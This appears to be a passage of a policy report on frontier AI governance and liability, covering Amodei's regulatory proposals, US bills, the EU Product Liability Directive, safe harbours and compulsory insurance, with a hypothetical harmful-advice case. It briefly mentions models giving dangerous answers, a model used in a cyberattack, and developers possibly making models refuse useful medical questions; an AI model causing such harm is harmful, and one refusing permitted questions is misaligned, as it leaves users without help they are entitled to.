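The advocates had good reason to object to the court test. Evidence about frontier models is usually ambiguous, as Anthropic found with its biology tests and METR found after studying the company for 11 weeks. No judge would find an imminent catastrophe on evidence like that, so a government that has to prove one will almost always lose. If developers had to show that their models were safe instead, they would sometimes have to wait. Anthropic could answer that officials with an easier test might block harmless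 models for political reasons, and it has more cause than most companies to worry about that after its dispute with the Pentagon.

In his November essay, Amodei moved back towards the tougher position. Under his proposal, developers would have to assess a frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally. This requirement would cover the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Developers would also have to disclose serious incidents publicly. Companies that complied would still be liable for harm under ordinary tort law (InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026)). The government could block a model whose safeguards were too weak for its abilities.

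Amodei also wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to help build its successors. Anthropic has started with 14 days, and exempts safety work (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)). METR's assessment took 78 days, so 14 days is too short for outsiders to do work of that depth, but 60 to 90 days would be about enough.

OpenAI published another proposal in June, a blueprint for what it called "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into federal ones. It appeared in the same week as a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan (Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had already introduced a much stricter testing bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation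 Act, in September 2025. It would require developers to put their most advanced models through a testing programme at the Department of Energy before deploying them, or pay at least $1 million a day. Because the government would do the testing itself, companies could not choose a lenient auditor, but the department would need to hire the same scarce experts.

Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, and their leaders have supported new AI rules, though the White House may resist them (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

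### Objections from rivals and from safety advocates

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video start-up Argil, thinks Amodei's plan would let the leading developers write the rules and shut everyone else out, because only the leading developers can afford the lawyers. He also complains that Amodei has written pages about how to control AI but nothing about how to control the officials who could switch it off. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a post on the conservative blog Hot Air, alleges that the evaluators belong to a network of people tied to Anthropic by money, friendship and marriage, and that compulsory audits would therefore give Anthropic's friends power over its competitors.

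The second complaint is stronger than the first as a point about design. A rival could fairly object if METR became its only possible examiner, though this doesn't show that METR's work is biased. Licensing several evaluators and assigning them at random would mostly solve this problem. To avoid shutting out small companies, legislators can exempt them from most duties, as California did in SB 53. The companies most at risk are those just below the leaders, which might have to wait for the few qualified testers while the leaders already had theirs in place.

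Amodei has an obvious interest in rules that Anthropic already partly follows. But a company that only wanted protection would normally ask for immunity from lawsuits, and he asks for the opposite. The October draft would override state laws, which fits the critics' suspicions better.

Some experts, by contrast, think the November plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances, and Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control" (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026)). If these critics are right that nobody knows how to make such systems safe, an audit can only confirm that a company followed procedures that don't work. An auditor could still be useful to safety advocates, because officials enforcing a ban would need somebody inside the companies to tell them when a model was nearing the prohibited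 level of power.

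## Rules and proposals on who pays for harm

Audits may prevent some accidents, but whether people hurt in the others are compensated depends on liability law and on whether the company can afford to pay. From 9 December 2026, EU member states must hold makers of defective software liable without proof of carelessness, whatever the makers have promised in their published policies. In the United States, a bill in Congress would make it easier to sue AI developers, while other proposals would shield developers that meet certain conditions.

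### Software as a product in the European Union

The *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), from the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, replaces a 1985 law. It defines software, including AI systems, as a product, whether people download it or use it over the internet. This settles for Europe a question that OpenAI and the Raines are still disputing in California. Free, open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

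If Ruth lived in Germany and Halden released its model there after the new rules took effect, she would have to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. She would not have to show that Halden was careless, so she would not have to prove that the pharmacists would have caught the error, which was the hardest part of her American negligence claim.

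Halden's one good remaining argument would be that the directive doesn't treat information as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours. The columnist had meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a painful skin reaction. The court held that bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product. Halden would compare its model's answer to that column. Ruth could reply that software produced the answer, and that under the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour is liable for harm the behaviour causes. Her reading is probably better, but the courts will have to decide.

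The directive also makes her case easier to prove. Once she has shown that her claim is plausible, the court can order Halden to disclose relevant evidence, and even to compile documents that don't yet exist. The court must presume that the product was defective if any of these is true:

- Halden doesn't disclose the evidence.
- The product broke a compulsory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
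- The damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.

If Ruth establishes a defect and her injury is typical of it, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury. If the technology makes either point excessively difficult to prove, she only has to show that it is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the model works to show this difficulty. Halden can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

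Halden's deleted promise matters less here than in an American negligence case, because the promise was voluntary and breaking it wouldn't trigger a presumption. But Ruth's lawyer would ask for the files about the deletion, and Halden would risk a presumption against it if it withheld them.

If Halden and the pharmacy company are both liable, she could claim the full amount from either one and leave them to divide the cost. Neither can use its contract terms to limit what it owes her. If Halden is based outside the EU, she can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU.

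### The harms and defences it recognises

The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. This would help the American plaintiffs who survived and are suing over psychological harm, if they lived in Europe. The directive also covers damage to property, except property used only for work, and the loss of data not used for work. Purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination aren't covered on their own. Only individuals can claim, so a company such as Hugging Face could not.

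| Defence | Limits | Possible use by an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| The maker never put the product on the market or into service | The maker must prove it | OpenAI could raise it for the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack |
| The defect appeared after release | Fails if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update under the maker's control | Rarely available, because developers can nearly always update their models |
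| Nobody could have discovered the defect | Depends on the most advanced knowledge available to anyone, not on what the maker knew | Difficult for well-known faults, such as inventing facts |
| The defect resulted from obeying the law | Covers legal requirements only | Following a voluntary industry standard isn't enough |
| Another company's design or instructions caused the defect | Only for the maker of a component | Halden could blame the way the pharmacy company set up the helpline |

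The second row matters most for companies that keep changing their models. If Halden's model gave safe answers in May and an update in July made it dangerous, Halden couldn't defend itself by pointing to the May version. But a later improvement doesn't by itself prove that the earlier version was defective, so OpenAI's parental controls wouldn't be enough to prove a defect in a European case like the Raines'.

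OpenAI would also find it harder to blame the user. Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider its foreseeable uses, including predictable misuse by children. They can reduce the award if the victim was careless, but not because a hacker helped cause the damage.

### Which countries have adopted the rules

Member states have to write the directive into national law by 9 December, and many will be late. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) listed only Hungary and Croatia as finished in early November. Another 12 countries had started, and 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress.

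At least two more countries have passed laws to implement the EU's new Product Liability Directive. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that Germany published its law on 27 October, and Saeima's *Stiprina patērētāju tiesības saņemt atlīdzību par kaitējumu* reports that Latvia's parliament passed one on 29 October. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee has backed a bill that would take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Ireland's government has indicated that it will meet the deadline, but it had not published a draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

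These delays could hurt victims, because people generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. Someone injured in France before France puts the directive into national law would have to rely on existing French law, which judges must read in line with the directive as far as they can. She might also be able to sue France. The Court of Justice allowed such claims in *Francovich* (1991), after Italy failed to protect workers whose employers had become insolvent.

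The old rules still apply to products already on the market, so they cover an AI model released in November. But Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a substantial modification or update after the deadline may bring an older product under the new rules. The directive itself treats only a substantially modified product as new, so developers and victims will probably argue over how much an update must change a product before the new rules apply.

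The rules are supposed to be the same everywhere, but Finland and Sweden dropped the word "excessive" from the test of how difficult a point must be to prove, according to Eversheds Sutherland. Germany's evidence rules go further than the directive's, because its courts can order disclosure from suppliers and other outsiders as well as from the defendant. If Ruth sued only the pharmacy company, she could still ask for Halden's documents, though a supplier may refuse to reveal its trade secrets.

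Deutscher Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026) records objections to the government's draft from both German industry and consumer groups. Julian Kulaga of the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry warned that the draft would raise prices and put trade secrets at risk. Felix Methmann of the Federation of German Consumer Organisations wanted victims to be able to demand documents before suing. Gerhard Wagner, a law professor, saw little need for that, because a company that knows it will have to hand over documents in court has a reason to show them earlier to discourage a hopeless suit.

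Kulaga's concern about secrets is reasonable, because a model's training data can be very valuable to a rival. The Bundestag partly addressed it by letting an independent expert examine sensitive material that only the parties' lawyers can see. The concern about prices is weaker, because someone has to pay for the injuries under any rule. Without liability, the injured person pays instead of the maker and its customers.

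Britain's Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed in October that software and AI should count as products there too, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). The Commission's final report is due in late 2027.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a company's breach of a legal duty of care led to an AI system's harmful output. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025 amid worries about over-regulation (Micallef Grimaud 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*).

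The withdrawal mainly affects people whose losses fall outside the product rules. For example, a job applicant whom an AI system rejects because of her race, or a small firm that loses money on bad AI advice, must rely on other laws, which often differ between countries. Neither the AI Act nor the new product rules give the small firm a right to compensation, though opponents of the proposal could fairly argue that it overlapped with both and that courts should try those laws first.

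### Protection in exchange for certification

American proposals include legal protection for developers that meet a higher standard of care, an exchange that Europe's directive doesn't offer. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) suggests that the government license private bodies to certify these developers. Joining would be voluntary. Developers that joined would gain a safe harbour from injury claims arising from users' misuse of their models, but would still be liable under consumer-protection and civil-rights laws.

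Ball thinks government regulators would adapt too slowly to AI. Several private bodies could try different methods and compete, and his proposal includes safeguards to stop them from competing by being lenient with developers. These bodies would certify whole companies, because individual models change almost weekly. Certification would then cover a developer's internal models and research practices, where the Hugging Face attack began.

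Exchanging legal protection for certification could make the public safer if certification requires precautions that companies wouldn't otherwise take. A certifier could also refuse a careless company before anyone was hurt. But the exchange could leave victims without compensation. If a certified developer's model helped a criminal attack a hospital, the patients couldn't sue the developer, only the criminal, who probably couldn't pay. A jury also couldn't decide, as the judges did in *The T.J. Hooper*, that the whole industry's precautions were too weak.

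The safe harbour's reach would depend heavily on how the law defined misuse. Ruth asked an ordinary question, so the safe harbour wouldn't affect her claim. But in the Raine case, OpenAI argues that Adam misused ChatGPT by breaking its terms of use. If the law defined misuse by the developer's own terms, a company could gain more protection from lawsuits by prohibiting more uses. To prevent this, legislators would have to write the definition themselves.

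California considered a similar exchange in SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025. The original bill gave certified developers a defence against claims for injury and property damage. The defence wasn't limited to misuse, so it might have defeated Ruth's claim too. The bill didn't become law that year. Legislators did pass SB 53, which gives companies no such defence.

The RISE Act, which US Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed in June 2025, would protect AI developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their tools, provided that the developers publish technical information and the rules for their models' behaviour, and keep both up to date. That would give companies a good reason to announce changes, but a company could still weaken its rules and keep its immunity if it published the new ones promptly.

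### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would define AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court over careless design, inadequate warnings or unreasonably dangerous defects. The U.S. attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue. Developers couldn't use contracts to take away users' rights, and a customer that substantially modified a system could be liable as if it were the developer. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it.

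Its supporters can point to the Raines, who have spent more than a year in court without a ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product. A federal definition would spare future families from having to argue that question. It would also stop a developer from relying on terms of use that few people read.

Opponents worry that developers of general-purpose models would face claims over many uses they never planned, and that small companies couldn't afford the lawyers. Developers might also make their models refuse useful questions about medicine or mental health, although courts could take that loss into account when weighing a design's risks against its benefits. A statute also can't settle whether the Constitution protects a chatbot's answers as speech.

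### How the rules affect one decision

Suppose a developer can spend $2 million on a precaution that cuts the chance of a $500 million accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The expected loss is the chance of the accident multiplied by its cost:

$$2\% \times \$500\text{m} = \$10\text{m} \qquad\qquad 1\% \times \$500\text{m} = \$5\text{m}$$

The precaution costs $2 million and reduces expected loss by $5 million, so society gains $3 million. Whether the developer gains depends on the rule. The table assumes that victims can prove their case, that the developer can pay in full, and that a user's misuse causes the accident, since Ball's safe harbour covers only misuse. Strict liability here means the developer pays for the accident even if the developer was careful.

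| Rule | Developer's expected cost with the precaution | Developer's expected cost without it | Who pays if the accident happens despite the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $2m | $10m | The victims |
| Strict liability | $7m | $10m | The developer |
| Safe harbour that requires the precaution | $2m | $10m, because the developer loses its protection and is negligent | The victims |
| Safe harbour that doesn't require it | $2m | Nothing | The victims |

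Under negligence, a reasonable company takes a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it prevents. Judge Learned Hand put this test into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A developer that spends the $2 million meets the test and owes nothing if the accident happens anyway. Under strict liability it would also take the precaution, but would have to compensate the victims. In the last row the developer saves money by doing nothing and the victims bear the full $10 million expected loss, so the value of a safe harbour depends on which precautions the certifier lists.

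The result for negligence also depends heavily on the assumption about how often claimants can prove their case. If only one claim in ten succeeded, skipping the $2 million precaution would cost the developer $1 million on average. Europe's presumptions of defect and causation are meant to make product claims easier to prove.

Now suppose the developer has only $100 million, so it can't pay for all the harm. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Under strict liability, its expected payment is 2 per cent of $100 million, or $2 million, without the precaution and 1 per cent, or $1 million, with it. The precaution would save it $1 million but cost $2 million, so it skips the precaution. If the accident happens, $400 million of the victims' losses go uncompensated.

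A negligence rule gives this developer slightly more reason to be careful, because the precaution removes all of its liability instead of half. The developer would spend $2 million to save $2 million, so it would be indifferent. Any doubt about whether victims could prove their case would give it a reason to skip the precaution.

### What compulsory insurance would change

If the law made the developer insure against strict liability for the full $500 million, an insurer pricing at exactly the expected cost would charge $10 million without the precaution and $5 million with it. The developer would spend $2 million on the precaution to save $5 million in premiums, and the victims would receive full compensation.

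The precaution lowers the premium by 1 per cent of the insured sum, so it saves more than $2 million only if the insured sum exceeds $200 million. A law that required only $100 million of cover would therefore not change the developer's decision.

The insurer also has to know whether the developer took the precaution. If it can't tell and charges everyone $10 million, the developer saves nothing by being careful, so it has even less incentive than before, when it had $1 million at stake. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else pays for the damage. A deductible, the part of a loss that the policyholder pays, wouldn't solve the problem. Even if the developer had to pay the first $100 million, the precaution would save it only $1 million. The insurer would have to inspect the company or refuse to cover it without the precaution.

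Insurance can't compensate victims who have no claim under the other rules in the table. Under negligence, an insurer pays only when the developer is liable, so people harmed by a careful developer still get nothing. Under a safe harbour, the developer has no liability to insure.

### What insurers cover and exclude

An ordinary business liability policy covers injuries and property damage, and most older policies don't mention AI. An insurer may therefore have to pay for an AI accident it didn't consider when it set the price, which many insurers want to avoid. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. A business whose policy includes one could be uninsured if its chatbot hurts a customer.

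Some specialists now sell cover that other insurers exclude. In 2025 Armilla, a start-up backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, began offering policies that pay legal claims when an AI tool performs worse than it did at Armilla's first assessment. Such a policy would suit the pharmacy company better than Halden because it covers a particular tool doing a particular job.

Frontier developers need far larger policies. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of its sources said the real figure was much lower. Even $300 million wouldn't cover the accident in the example. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to settle claims.

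California law also doesn't let insurers pay for a policyholder's wilful acts or for punitive damages. If the Raines prove intentional misconduct, OpenAI may have to pay much of the award itself. OpenAI can afford to, but a family suing a poorer company might do better to prove carelessness, which insurance may cover.

### When insurers make companies safer

Paying claims doesn't necessarily make anyone safer. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has an interest in the answer, although his employer didn't fund the study.

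Insurers can make policyholders more careful by charging careless companies more, inspecting them, requiring safety measures as a condition of cover, and refusing claims from companies that break the conditions. Some insurers have also paid for safety research or lobbied for stricter laws. But others have set prices too low to win customers, or helped policyholders avoid liability by complying only on paper and hiding information. The last practice would worsen the problem Ramakrishnan identified with recording safety test results.

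According to Trout, insurers can do the most good where other pressures on a company are weakest. Customers may abandon a chatbot that keeps giving bad answers, so its developer has a commercial reason to fix it. Customers have much less reason to leave over a small risk of a catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people. Competition, overconfident founders and the hope of a government rescue can also lead developers to neglect such risks. But ordinary insurance policies usually exclude catastrophes.

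He therefore wants a narrow law that requires the few largest developers to insure against catastrophes. A single specialised insurer would cover them all, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own together. The law would bar a developer from using an insurer that it alone owns, because the developer would then be insuring itself. He also finds that insurance works best with strict liability.

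Ball wants several rival certifiers, while Trout prefers one insurer, partly because rivals might undercut one another and overlook risks. An insurer has a better reason than a certifier to be strict, since it loses money when it misjudges a company. But a mutual insurer owned by the leading developers might keep their secrets or overcharge new competitors, so an outside regulator would have to supervise it.

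The nuclear industry offers some support for the idea. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators must carry private insurance, and after a very large accident all of them must contribute to a shared fund. Each operator can therefore lose money through another's carelessness. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. But insurers know much more about reactors than about frontier models, and Congress capped the industry's total liability at an amount a major disaster could exceed.

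The same limit would apply to AI. The worst accidents OpenAI plans for in its safety framework would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which is more than private insurers could pay. For harm on that scale, insurance could help only by making an accident less likely, and governments would have to pay most of the cost.

Europe has started to consider whether defendants will be able to pay. The directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies, preferably without public money. According to A&O Shearman, Germany's parliament has made a non-binding request for the government to examine compulsory insurance for the representatives of non-EU manufacturers and a privately financed fund.

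An insurer could also make it expensive for a company to weaken its own safety policy. Suppose Halden's insurer had covered it on condition that pharmacists checked the model before each release. In March, Halden would have had to tell the insurer that it was dropping the check, and the insurer could have raised the premium or cancelled the policy before Ruth rang the helpline. If Halden had hidden the change, the insurer might have refused to pay, which would punish Halden but could leave Ruth without compensation. Compulsory car insurance often makes the insurer pay the victim first and then recover the money from the policyholder. A law on AI insurance would need a similar rule.
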